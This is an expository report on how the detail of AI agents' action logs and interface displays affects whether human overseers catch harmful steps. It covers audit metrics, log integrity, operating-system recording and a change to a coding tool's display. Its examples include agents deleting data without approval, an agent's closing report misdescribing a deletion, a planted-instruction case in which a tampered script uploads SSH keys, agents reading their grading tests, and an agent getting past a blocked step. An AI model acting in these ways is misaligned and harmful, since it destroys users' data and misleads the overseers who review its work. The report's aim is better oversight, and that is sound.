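# How the level of detail in AI agents' action logs affects what human overseers notice

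## What an action log contains and how a step can go unnoticed

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task by issuing commands, such as opening files, running programs, filling in web forms and sending messages. The software around it usually records those commands in an action log, which can contain dozens or thousands of entries for a single task. Few people read that much, so the overseer, who has to notice and correct the agent's mistakes, usually gets a shortened account. It may combine several commands on one line or consist of a paragraph in which the agent describes its own work. Shortening the log saves a lot of reading but can remove the one entry the overseer needed to see. Researchers in software engineering, security and human–computer interaction have begun to ask how often that happens and how much detail an overseer needs.

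### Agents, tool calls and logs

Definitions of "agent" vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, set working criteria rather than choosing one definition. Among other requirements, a system had to pursue a broad goal without step-by-step instructions, reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, and have write access to a computer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers build agents by giving a general-purpose AI model tools such as a memory or a web browser. The report calls the code that connects the model to its tools "scaffolding", while other researchers call it the harness.

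A tool call is one structured request from the model to the harness, which carries it out and returns the result. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists the parts of a request: an identifier, the name of the tool, and the input, which might be a file path or the full text of a shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system). The identifier lets the harness match each result to its request.

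One sentence from a user can set off many of these calls, because the model starts with almost no information about the files. It requests a directory listing, then a file, proposes an edit, runs the tests, gets an error and tries something else. This loop ends when the model replies without requesting another tool. According to Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a session may go through hundreds of such rounds. Some tools run on the model provider's servers, where several web searches may finish before the developer's program receives anything. The program then has to rely on the provider's list of what ran.

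The action log is the record of these calls. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes agent logs as semi-structured, with fixed fields such as identifiers and timestamps surrounding free text such as prompts and results. The recording code can run inside the agent's own framework or at a boundary that the agent's commands have to cross, such as a gateway or the operating system.

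*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes three records of a coding session: the plan the agent states, the log of its calls, and the self-report, a closing message in which it describes what it did. The model writes the plan and the self-report, but the harness logs the calls as they happen, so a reader can check both accounts against a record the model did not write.

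*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses "trace" to mean everything an interface shows a reviewer: planned steps, descriptions of actions and the reasons for them, summaries of groups of actions, references, and screenshots. Engineers often use "trace" for the raw record as well, which is unfortunate because steps can go unnoticed when the two differ.

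### One run at five levels

In an invented example, a researcher asks a coding agent to tidy a repository, the folder that holds a project's code. The agent makes 60 tool calls, about the average for the real sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied. It reads files, renames modules, removes dead code and runs the tests. Call 41 is the shell command `rm -rf build .cache runs`, which deletes three folders without asking for confirmation. The next build will recreate `build` and `.cache`, but `runs` held the only copies of 300 result files from six weeks of experiments.

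| Level | What a reader would see of the run | What remains of the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system events | Several thousand lines: processes starting, files opening, files disappearing | 300 separate removals, each with a file path, among many routine ones |
| Tool calls | 60 entries with inputs and results | One entry: `rm -rf build .cache runs` |
| Grouped steps | About a dozen lines | "Ran 6 shell commands" |
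| Plan steps | Four lines with ticks | "Remove unused files" |
| Closing report | One paragraph | "I cleaned up build artefacts and temporary files. All tests pass." |

The thousands of lines at the top are realistic. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, ran an agent in test containers under strace, a Linux tool that records the requests programs make to the operating system. They logged about 3,500 events per session on average, even though they tracked only 15 kinds of event. Software can condense such a stream. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, captured 521 events during one staged attack on a coding agent and merged them into 37.

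The operating-system record lists all 300 lost files, but it doesn't show why they were deleted or that the researcher had only asked for a tidy-up. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a gap between intent and action. A tool-call monitor might record a successful "execute script", while an operating-system monitor records a process writing to a file, and neither record explains the other.

In a log of tool calls, the only sign of the loss is one word, `runs`, in a command whose other two targets are harmless. A reader has to know what that folder holds to notice the loss. If the agent in this invented example had run `make clean`, which executes whatever deletion script the project contains, the folder's name would probably not appear in the tool call at all. Zhong and colleagues found throughout 290 public reports of agents misusing files that the text of a command does not determine its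 effect, because the same program does different things with different arguments in different places. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes the same limit in the context of liability. In one of its cases, an agent purged a user's emails. If the agent did so through a shell command, an automatic check of the record could flag an unapproved shell call, but not the emails that the call deleted.

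Grouping actions under a label removes even the command from the log. For example, in one job log from *GH-AWTrace* (2026), a dataset of agent runs on the code-hosting service GitHub, a shell command appears under the label "Publish triage summary for issue #50643 (shell)". A reader learns that the command involved `cat`, a program that prints files, only because a permission rule blocked it. The agent then said it would try a different approach and soon reported success.

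The plan line in the invented run is not a lie either, because the agent wrote "Remove unused files" before it had looked into `runs`, and the tick beside it means only that the step finished. The closing report is inaccurate, since saved results are not build artefacts, but it reads like an accurate report of a cleanup.

Products often offer several of these levels at once. Magentic-UI, the interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, lists each plan step with its individual actions underneath, and then gives a final answer. When the user collapses a step, a summary replaces its actions.

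### Capture detail and display detail

Two separate settings, capture detail and display detail, determine what information a reader can get from an action log. Capture detail is how finely the software records events, including which fields it keeps for each one. Display detail is how finely the interface shows those events by default. A product can record everything but display only a single sentence, or it can display every entry of a log that contains almost nothing.

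A detail hidden by the interface can be recovered only if the log recorded it. If the interface folds call 41 into "Ran 6 shell commands" and the log kept the command text, the researcher can open the line and find the deletion, even a week later. If the log kept only the tool's name and the time, opening the line shows six entries that read "shell". The collapsed line looks the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it whether the log kept the commands.

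*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction using the example of a database call. A log that notes the call but omits the query and the returned data records that the action happened, but not enough to reconstruct it. Investigators can later gather whatever evidence survives, but they cannot recreate evidence that no software captured. Wang and colleagues describe a tool that reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but they class its output as inference, further removed from what anyone observed.

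The research framework in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) stores the full context the model received before each call, every tool call, and every change to workspace files. No one would read all of that, and a reader rarely needs to. *HANSEL* (2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that searches, fails, rewords the search and fails again. The log includes every click and scroll, though none of those attempts contributes to the answer. So there is a decent case for recording much more than the interface shows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats recording and display as separate tasks for developers, who should build logging that captures inputs, calls and outcomes, and also build interfaces that let end users inspect what an agent did for them.

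Readers may still miss a step that they could recover from the log, because they need a reason to open the line that records it.

### Consequential steps

The trace could omit most of the 60 calls in the hypothetical run without harm. It needs to include the consequential steps, which are those that change the result, are hard to undo, affect other people, or settle a choice the user would have wanted to make.

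A list of dangerous commands can narrow down a log, but it also matches routine steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched 355,942 tool calls for forced pushes (which overwrite a shared code history), hard resets and recursive deletes, and 0.3% matched. The same search would match call 41, but it would also match a deletion of `build` alone, which programmers often do.

Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, describe a team whose agents twice issued `DROP TABLE`, the command that deletes a database table, against live production systems. That sounds like a disaster. In both cases the target was a scratch table that the developer had created shortly before and meant to rebuild, and the team lost no production data. (Salomon and colleagues work for a security vendor and offer the story as an anonymised illustration, with no claim about how common such cases are.)

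A command list is worse at revealing the opposite case, in which an ordinary-looking step does serious harm. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) includes a session in which a developer wanted help with passwordless login. The agent edited configuration files, which is among the most ordinary steps a coding agent takes. The files were for Terraform, a tool that changes cloud systems to match a written description, and the edits caused Terraform to rebuild the store of user accounts. The developer later wrote that the changes had destroyed existing user data.

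*Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that reads "clean up old records" as permission for bulk deletion. Whether the agent has done something wrong depends on what the user meant, and the command is the same either way. The paper proposes that the platform sort calls into reversible, compensable (a later action can make up for them) and irreversible, and require extra authorisation for the irreversible ones. This seems a sensible first sort, and it would catch call 41 if the platform could tell that `runs` has no copy.

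An agent's choice can matter even when it involves no risky command. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had an agent work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, although residency affects the price, and only two of the twelve participants noticed. Nothing in that run was irreversible, yet the assumption changed the answer. Designers of a trace therefore can't tell from the log alone which steps matter, because that also depends on where a command runs and on what the user knows and wants.

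### From a bad step to a caught one

An overseer who relies on the trace catches a bad step only if the software recorded it, the interface showed it, the overseer noticed it, and the overseer judged it to be wrong. This report uses these four conditions to organise the evidence; they are not a published model. Their main use is to distinguish a fix for one condition from a fix for another. For example, a better display can't show a deletion that was never logged, and a researcher who reads only the closing paragraph can miss a deletion even if the log is perfect. Measurements would also make it possible to estimate a probability for each condition.

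People also discover bad steps in other ways, mostly by running into the damage. Zhong and colleagues examined how users learned of the harm in their public reports, and where this was known, 83% had noticed it immediately. That figure probably overstates how often people notice harm, since people who never notice a loss don't report it. Noticing damage is also a poor substitute for catching the step, because 40% of the reports in which the chance of recovery was known described harm that no one could fully reverse.

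A reviewer who reads each line carefully may still miss the harm. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues that harm from agents lies in a sequence of actions, not in any single one. Suppose the agent in the invented run had moved the only backup of the results into `runs` at call 12 while tidying up. Call 12 would look like good housekeeping, and call 41 like a clean-up of old output. The reviewer would have to connect the two calls to see that the results are about to be lost for good, which is harder if the display puts them in different groups.

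Judging a step is the easiest stage to forget, because the work seems finished once someone has seen the step. One participant in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and remarked that this rather defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway. Another noticed that the agent had returned only five of six matching recipes and called that "probably good enough". That may well have been right, since the recipes were for the participant's own use, and prompting for a correction would only have wasted time. In other cases the reader lacks the information needed to judge. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that knowing an agent made a call does not reveal who authorised it or whether anyone checked the result. If a colleague of the researcher found `rm -rf build .cache runs` in the log, they could see the full command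 and still reasonably assume that somebody had asked for it.

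## What a log must record for a step to be recoverable

A log can record that an agent called a database but omit what the agent asked for. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues call such a step covered, because the log holds some information about it, but not recoverable, because nobody can reconstruct what the agent did.

### Coverage and fidelity

Suppose an agent makes five calls to a company's database while preparing a report on inactive customers. The log records only the time and tool name of each call.

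| Entry in the log | Query the agent sent (not in the log) |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 `db.execute` | `SELECT name, email FROM customers` |
| 14:02:12 `db.execute` | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders` |
| 14:02:15 `db.execute` | `UPDATE customers SET status = 'inactive' WHERE last_order < '2025-01-01'` |
| 14:02:19 `db.execute` | `DELETE FROM customers WHERE status = 'inactive'` |
| 14:02:21 `db.execute` | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers` |

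The call at 14:02:19 deletes customers, and its entry differs from the others only in the time.

Nian and colleagues measure coverage with the action coverage rate (ACR). Let $S_{rel}$ be the steps that matter to an audit, such as tool calls, file operations and approvals, and let $\hat F(s)$ be the fields about step $s$ that a reader can recover from the log. Then

$$ACR = \frac{|\{s \in S_{rel} : \hat F(s) \neq \emptyset\}|}{|S_{rel}|}$$

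ACR is the share of relevant steps for which at least one field survives. The log above has an entry for all five calls, so its ACR is 5/5 = 1.

Record fidelity (RF) measures how much of each covered step survives. $F_{obs}(s)$ is the smallest set of fields that a reader needs to reconstruct the step's outside effect, and $S_{cov}$ is the set of covered steps:

$$RF = \frac{1}{|S_{cov}|} \sum_{s \in S_{cov}} \frac{|F_{obs}(s) \cap \hat F(s)|}{|F_{obs}(s)|}$$

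For a database call, the necessary fields are plausibly the tool's name, the query and the result. The log kept only the name for each call, so RF is 1/3. Even this score is too high, because the formula weights every field equally and the name `db.execute` doesn't help anyone find the deletion. If an auditor also counted the time as a necessary field, RF would rise to 1/2, but no one could learn any more from the log.

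A second log might record everything about four of the five calls but omit the deletion. Its ACR would be 4/5 and its RF would be 1, since RF averages only over covered steps. This log is better for most purposes but arguably worse here, because a reader of the first log can at least see that something happened at 14:02:19 and ask the database administrator about it.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing in agents, gives a longer list of what the record of a tool call must include: the tool, its schema (the definition of the inputs it accepts), the argument values, the result, and the later steps that used the result. Those later steps matter for the query at 14:02:10 because a list of email addresses is harmless in a draft report but serious in a message to outsiders.

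### The five dimensions of an audit

An incident investigator wants to know which action caused the incident, in what context the agent acted, whether the action broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is sound. Nian and colleagues represent the answers as a verdict with five slots, $V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$, and match each slot with a property of the system.

| Dimension | Question | Main measures |
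|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | ACR and RF |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the log shows, and how much activity the missing phases contain |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | Share of rules that the log can settle |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a full chain back to whoever started them |
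| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Level of protection against changes, from 0 to 3 |

Lifecycle coverage is perhaps the least obvious of these. In the paper's example, an agent reads customer records and then sends an email, and the log shows both actions. It omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier email, that the agent changed the content and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those phases, an auditor can't distinguish a run in which nothing was blocked from one in which the agent got around a block. The percentage of phases logged can also mislead on its own, because a log that records 90% of them may be missing one phase or a thousand.

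Responsibility is hard to trace once agents delegate. If agent A hands a task to agent B, and B uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service, the log may record only B. Similarly, a colleague who finds `rm -rf build .cache runs` in a log may assume that somebody asked for it, but the command alone doesn't show whether anyone did. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample log entry that would help, because it links each tool call to the session, the plan step and the permission token the agent used. The entry also counts how often the plan has changed since the user approved it.

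Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if every main measure reaches a threshold set by the deploying organisation. They give no guidance on setting the thresholds, and they argue only informally that five dimensions are enough. The framework is useful as a checklist because each dimension can fail while the other four look fine.

### Why more entries don't replace a missing field

Some rules, such as "this tool requires prior user approval", are precise enough for a program to check. A check against the log can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log has too little information to tell, which Nian and colleagues write as $\bot$.

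Their Proposition 1 concerns the undecidable outcome, $\bot$. Let $F_\pi$ be the fields that rule $\pi$ requires, and let $S_\pi$ be the steps whose entries could help to decide it. If any field in $F_\pi$ is missing from the entries of every step in $S_\pi$, the outcome is $\bot$. This follows almost directly from what "required" means, since a decision needs each field in $F_\pi$ to appear somewhere in those entries. Nian and colleagues admit that the result is not deep, but it is useful in practice because it holds however many events are logged.

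To check the rule that an agent must not delete customer records without approval, an overseer needs the text of each query. The five-line log doesn't include queries, and a year of logs in the same format, with ten million entries, would not help. A rule against reading email addresses can't be checked for the same reason. A limit of 100 database calls per run can be checked by counting the calls, so the log is enough to check one of these three rules.

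An investigator can sometimes do better than the proposition allows. If the rule forbids deletions outside office hours, the agent in the example complied whatever its queries contained, because every call took place just after two in the afternoon. The formal definition would still return $\bot$. But the person who designs the log can't count on a run turning out this way. It seems safer to list the rules, the questions and any legally required content first, and then choose the fields needed to cover them.

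### Evidence on gaps, cost and recovery

It is much less clear how often real logs have such gaps. Nian and colleagues draw on a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner, Agent Audit, searches source code for security weaknesses. It reported 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tool functions that accept unchecked input from the model.

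None of these findings is a missing log field. The inference that a project with basic security gaps is unlikely to produce trustworthy records is plausible but indirect. The count may also include many false alarms. When the team ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw is designed to trust its plugins. The scan is therefore very weak evidence of how many agent logs leave out arguments.

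Aegis, another of the team's tools, intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against rules, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. The rule checks blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Aegis also writes a signed record of each call with the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by at most 23.1 milliseconds. A run of 60 calls would take about half a second longer in total, while a single response from the model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds. Delay is therefore a weak reason for leaving arguments out of a log, though these tests didn't measure storage use or effects on privacy.

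The team also tested what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. Their method, implicit execution tracing, must be set up in advance because it slightly biases each agent's choice of words, as the agent writes, in a pattern that depends on a key. An auditor with access to the registry of patterns can later slide a window along the final text, score each stretch, and look for points where the best match changes. The tests used groups of four to six agents that passed work along a chain, through a central agent, or down a tree. The method attributed 82–87% of tokens (the word fragments that models write in) to the right agent, and the recovered segments overlapped the true ones by 81–84%. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, they reported agent-level attribution of only 21.5–24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for the other methods tested.

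These experiments recover who wrote which passage and roughly in what order, but they can't recover the text of a database query that nobody logged. Nian and colleagues also acknowledge that all three tools are their own and that they have not yet fully audited a single deployed system.

### Integrity levels

A complete record is worth little if someone can quietly edit it, and an agent with write access to a computer may be able to edit its own log. Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels:

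- Level 0, none: anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- Level 1, append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptographic link binds them together.
- Level 2, hash-chained: each entry carries a hash, a short code that depends on the content before it, so a change to one entry breaks the links that follow.
- Level 3, signed: digital signatures let an outsider verify the record without relying on the system that produced it.

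*K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that runs on the user's computer. The assistant adds each tool call as a line to a plain-text log in the project folder and never changes or deletes earlier lines. It also computes a hash of each file's contents, so a user can check whether a file is still the version a given step produced.

A hash chain gives weak protection if the log is stored where the agent can write, because a program that rewrites the whole file can also recompute the hashes. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) acknowledges a similar weakness in its own recorder, which keeps its evidence and its integrity file in the same writable area. Signing a log after an incident protects it only against later changes. A signature also can't add missing content, so a signed copy of the five-line database log would still lack the word `DELETE`.

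### One tool call, many operations

The database example treats one tool call as one step, but when an agent runs code, a single call may stand for an entire program. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) compared an agent's own log with a recording of what its programs asked the operating system to do. In one task, finding fabricated references in a bibliography, the agent ran a short piece of inline Python that looked up seven titles in Crossref, a registry of publications. The agent's log has one entry for this, while the recording shows 35 connections to Crossref. In another run of the same task, the agent launched Python five times, and the recorder counted 145 connections to Crossref alone.

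Those lookups were harmless, and a reader who knows Python could have worked out roughly what the inline code did. A log reveals less when the agent runs a script from a separate file. Bühler and colleagues constructed a case in which someone has tampered with the instructions for the bibliography task, so that the agent runs `scripts/sync_cache.sh` before it reports. The script uploads the user's private SSH keys, which give access to other computers, to an outside server. It then runs the validation the task expects, and the agent's log shows one command that finished successfully.

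An ACR of 1 means little until someone has said what counts as a step. This log could score perfectly on both of the earlier measures if only the tool call counts, because it records the call's name, arguments and result. The scores fall only if the auditor also counts file reads and network requests as steps. With one key on the machine, the log would then cover one of three relevant steps, because it records the command but not the reading of the key or the upload.

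Keeping a copy of every script the agent runs would close part of the gap. It would not help much when a script downloads more code or starts a program whose source is unavailable.

### Recording at the operating-system level

A program must send a request to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. A recorder in the operating system catches these requests from every script and subprocess, whichever tool call started them. In the case of the stolen keys, it shows the program `curl` opening the private key and then connecting to the outside server.

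AgentSight, which Zheng and colleagues built, uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the operating system's kernel. It records the agent's exchanges with the model, reading them at the encryption library, where they are in plain text. It also records program starts, file openings and network connections by the agent and everything it launches. AgentSight links an action to a model response using three clues: the process descends from the agent, the action follows the response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and a file name, address or command from the response reappears in the action. A second language model then checks the linked record for anything suspicious.

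Records of which process started which can't link a step to the agent when the work passes through a file. For example, an agent might write a script at noon that the computer's scheduler runs at midnight, in a process that the agent never started. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by marking every regular file that the agent's processes write and passing the mark to any process that later reads it. In a controlled test, the recorder reconstructed a chain of this kind that was absent from the application's own trace. The recorder deliberately marks too much, so when a marked child process ends, its parent takes on the mark even if no data passed between them.

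Operating-system records also show behaviour that test results don't. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the tests. Two of the researchers read summaries of the recordings and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 combinations. In six of these, the agent had read the test files used to grade it. This is good evidence against judging agents by results alone, but weaker evidence against relying on tool-call logs, which also record the command when an agent uses an ordinary one to open a test file.

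The slowdown from recording depends heavily on the method. AgentSight slowed three coding tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%, and Cui and colleagues measured 0.2% to 3.5%. Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown, although with ten runs per condition they could have detected only a large one. Wong and Chen tested a recorder that works on Windows, macOS and Linux by checking at intervals which processes are running. It lengthened their Linux workloads by 62% to 409%. Those workloads mainly handled files and started processes, whereas agents spend much of their time waiting for a model, so the percentages are not comparable.

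A more serious drawback of checking at intervals is that it can miss short processes. Wong and Chen's recorder caught 18 of 30 processes lasting about 16 milliseconds when it checked every 20 milliseconds, and none of them when it checked every 500 milliseconds. A small deletion can easily finish between checks.

All of these records contain little information about intent. A process number doesn't identify the agent or tool call responsible for the process, and matching by time can attribute one agent's action to another. Zheng and colleagues write that their three clues establish cause definitively, which seems too strong when several agents work at once. Wong and Chen are more cautious. Their optional matching program links a command to a process only when exactly one observed process fits, and it labels the link as inferred. It still made a wrong link in a test where the true process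 was missing from the data and one other process fit.

The same event can also be harmful in one task and routine in another. In a security test, Bühler and colleagues planted malicious instructions, and agents carried them out in 18 of 25 runs. Fixed rules applied to the recorded events flagged 14 of those 18 runs. In the other four, the script had added a hostile address to the project's settings for Git, the version-control program, so that a later upload could go there. Programmers add such addresses all the time, and the rules had no information showing that this task gave no reason to add one.

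Operating-system recording also covers only the local machine. In the database example, AgentSpy would log a connection to the database server but not the queries sent over it. The tool call with its arguments is therefore a better record of the `DELETE`, though the operating-system log is better for the stolen keys. An agent that both queries remote services and runs scripts needs both kinds of log.

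### Where, what and how to log

Wang and colleagues' survey of agent logs compares logging methods by ten criteria, grouped under "where," "what," and "how." The "where" criteria cover whether a method records whole runs, individual calls, or messages between agents and other components. The "what" criteria cover whether it records context, inputs and results, measurements such as time and cost, reasoning, and permissions. The "how" criteria cover whether the recording happens inside the agent's software or at a boundary.

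*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) presents a typical design for recording from inside the agent, with the log divided into three "surfaces". The operational surface records calls to the agent's own methods and their timing. The cognitive surface records prompts, responses and any reasoning the model writes out. The contextual surface records interactions with outside systems, such as web requests, database queries and file access. Shared identifiers and timestamps link the three, so a reader can trace a piece of reasoning to the call it led to, and then to the query that call sent.

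The contextual surface would probably reveal the deletion among the five database calls, because it stores the structure of each query and the number of rows. The operational surface might not. It saves a summary of each call's arguments and result, such as the number of arguments and the type of the result, to use two of AlSayyad and colleagues' examples. An entry like that shows that a call happened but doesn't hold enough detail to recover what the call did. Contextual recording also relies on altered versions of common Python libraries, so it would presumably miss a separate program that the agent starts from a shell. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal but report no measurements.

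Most of the logging methods in the survey also record from the inside, and only a few also observe from a boundary. Wang and colleagues report that these logs commonly include inputs and results, which suggests that the bare database log is worse than most, at least among research systems. Fewer methods record exchanges between agents, and fewer still record reasoning or permissions.

Missing reasoning is hard to fix. Bühler and colleagues point out that some model providers return reasoning only in encrypted form. Any reasoning the model does write out is its own account. Missing records of permission should be easier to fix, because the harness usually asks the user for approval itself and could record the answer with very little extra work. Without that record, an overseer can't tell whether the agent followed a rule that deletions need approval, even if the log lists every command.

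## How grouping hides steps, and when merging is safe

Readers usually see even a complete log with its steps grouped, so that one line represents several entries. Whether a group hides anything depends on what its line leaves out, and we can state this exactly with some notation.

### Grouping as a mapping

A grouping rule takes a run and returns a display, meaning what the reader sees before opening anything. In symbols, it is a function $g: R \to D$ from the possible runs to the possible displays. The function is many-to-one: a reader sees "Ran 6 shell commands" whichever six commands the agent ran. The runs that lead to a given display $d$ form the set

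$$g^{-1}(d) = \{r \in R : g(r) = d\}$$

A step is hidden if a harmless run and a harmful run that differ only in that step produce the same display. An overseer then can't tell the two runs apart by reading the display more carefully.

The usual answer is that the details are still there for anyone who opens the line. But the reader has to decide whether to open it, and unless they know something from elsewhere, they can only go by the display. If $r_0$ is the harmless run, $r_1$ is the harmful one, and $g(r_0) = g(r_1)$, then

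$$P(\text{open} \mid r_1) = P(\text{open} \mid r_0)$$

Someone who opens a tenth of such lines will find about a tenth of the harmful steps behind them, no better than picking lines at random. To find them all, they would have to open every line, and then the grouping saves no reading.

In practice, readers often know something that isn't in the log. The researcher in the invented run might remember that `runs` sits next to the build folders and worry about any clean-up. The equation describes a reader with no such clues, and a colleague who reviews the run a week later probably has few.

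Some rules are strictly finer than others. A list of three file names is finer than "Read 3 files", because a program can produce the second from the first, but not the reverse. The count therefore hides every step that the list hides. In this sense, adding a field to a display never hides anything new, but it can still make the display worse for people, who may skim past the line they need in a longer text. The mapping only describes what a perfect reader could tell, so finding out what real reviewers notice takes experiments.

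### Four grouping rules and one deletion

Call 41 in the invented run was `rm -rf build .cache runs`, which destroyed the only copies of 300 result files. Suppose call 41 in a second, otherwise identical run is `rm -rf build .cache`, which destroys nothing of value. Four common grouping rules produce the same log line for both runs.

| Grouping rule | Line in both runs | What the rule drops |
|---|---|---|
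| Count | "Ran 6 shell commands" | Which commands they were |
| Label by command type | "Deleted files" | Which folders the agent deleted |
| One line per plan step | "Remove unused files", with a tick | Every command the agent ran under the step |
| One success mark per batch | "Clean-up succeeded" | What each command did |

The count doesn't distinguish the two runs because call 41 is one shell command in both. A count of deleted folders would show three instead of two, but the researcher would notice only if they had expected two. The number of deleted files would differ by 300, but a build folder can hold thousands of files, so nobody would find the total odd.

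A label by command type is better, because it at least shows that something was deleted. Suppose that one run in 1,000 is harmful, that every harmful run shows "Deleted files", and that one harmless run in 20 shows it too. A reader who sees the label should raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to about 2%. That may be reason enough to open the line, even though both versions of call 41 would get the same label. The benefit depends on correct labels. If the agent had deleted the folders through `make clean`, a program that labels commands by name would probably have labeled the call something like "Ran build tool".

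Plan lines carry the least information of the four because the agent writes them before it does the work. If a plan has four steps and the agent ticks them off in order, every possible run must appear as one of five displays, from no ticks to four. A deletion can also end up under the wrong step. If the agent clears `runs` to free disk space while it is running the tests, the reader sees a tick next to "Run the tests".

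A success mark usually reflects the exit status, a number a program returns when it finishes, with zero meaning success. `rm -rf` returns zero both when it deletes a folder and when the folder doesn't exist, so the mark wouldn't show whether the command had deleted `runs`.

Batching commands can also hide a failed step. Suppose the agent runs `cp -r runs /backup; rm -rf runs` to back up its results before deleting the originals. When semicolons join commands, the shell returns only the status of the last one. If the copy fails because the disk is full, the deletion still runs, and the whole call is marked as a success. If the agent had used `&&` instead, the shell would have stopped after the failed copy. The harmless and harmful runs contain the same commands and differ only in whether the copy succeeded, which the single success mark doesn't show.

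The line for call 41 is easy to fix. "Deleted `build`, `.cache` and `runs`" still fits on one line, and it lets a reader who knows what `runs` holds tell the two runs apart. That change wouldn't help with the failed copy, where the display needs a mark for each command. Whether a group line is safe depends on the kind of harm being considered, so a designer who shortens a display has to decide which differences it must preserve.

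### The Claude Code display change

In early 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.20 of Claude Code, its coding agent for the terminal, which replaced the list of files the agent had read with a count (Sawers, 2026, *Claude Code hid file-access data*). Earlier versions had named each file, such as `package.json` or `README.md`, and given the number of lines. In the new version, users had to press a keyboard shortcut to see the names. A developer writing as Yoshi objected in a blog post titled "Claude Code is Being Dumbed Down", and the argument spread to the forum Hacker News.

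Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied there as bcherny. He wrote that when the product launched, the model could run unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, but now it often ran for minutes, hours or days. The longer runs produced more output than a terminal could comfortably show, and users had complained. Anthropic responded with "progressive disclosure", which shows the most relevant information first and lets the user ask for more. Staff had used the new display for over a month before its release, and Cherny said most users preferred it, though he gave no figures.

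Many of the developers who objected wanted to steer the agent rather than audit it. One chief technology officer said that in a large codebase, files containing the word "payment" may belong to different parts of the business, so the agent easily starts in the wrong place. He wanted to see the file names in the first three seconds and was then happy to turn to other work. Another had often used the names to interrupt the agent and give it more context, which saved tokens.

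Others asked what use a number was. Cherny answered that the team didn't want to hide everything, so that users would still have some understanding of what the model was doing. The count shows that the agent is reading rather than editing, but the line looks the same whether or not it is reading the right files. A developer who wants to check that would have to open the details every time.

The strongest objection in the same thread probably came from a screen-reader user. A sighted person can glance at a long output and skip most of it, but a screen reader speaks every line in order, so details that open with one keystroke can take a long time to hear. The old display had given this user a usable amount of information. With the file names gone from the default view, the user had to choose between "no information" and "all information".

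One developer said he had reported to Anthropic in January 2026 that Claude Code had read his SSH key file, and that he wouldn't have known the extent of the problem if the display hadn't listed the file. Another replied that nobody is secure if their safety depends on catching one message in a flood of output, and that an agent could just as well steal the key from inside a test script. That is right, and the tampered script that Bühler and colleagues built did much the same, but it is a weak reason to remove file names from the display. They take up very little space, and without them a user can't notice even a direct read.

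Cherny also expected to hide more in future, as models make fewer mistakes and users trust them more, although he didn't think the time had come. However, the same models also take more steps, so a run can contain more mistakes even if each step is less likely to be wrong. In an invented example, a 60-step run in which 1% of steps are bad contains 0.6 bad steps on average, while a 600-step run with half that error rate contains 3. Whether hiding more steps becomes safer over time depends on how fast error rates fall compared with how fast runs lengthen, and on how bad the remaining errors are.

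Anthropic kept the counts as the default but changed verbose mode, which had shown nearly everything, including the model's written reasoning. Cherny's team altered it to show file paths and search patterns, and moved the rest behind the shortcut Ctrl+O. This gave the objectors roughly the display they had lost, but the mode's name still suggested a lot of text, and several of them kept refusing to use it. Cherny conceded that the team should probably have renamed it. Another developer had scripts that saved the old verbose output as a log, so the change also affected his records. One user found that Ctrl+O expanded only the last four messages, and that seeing earlier ones took a second shortcut.

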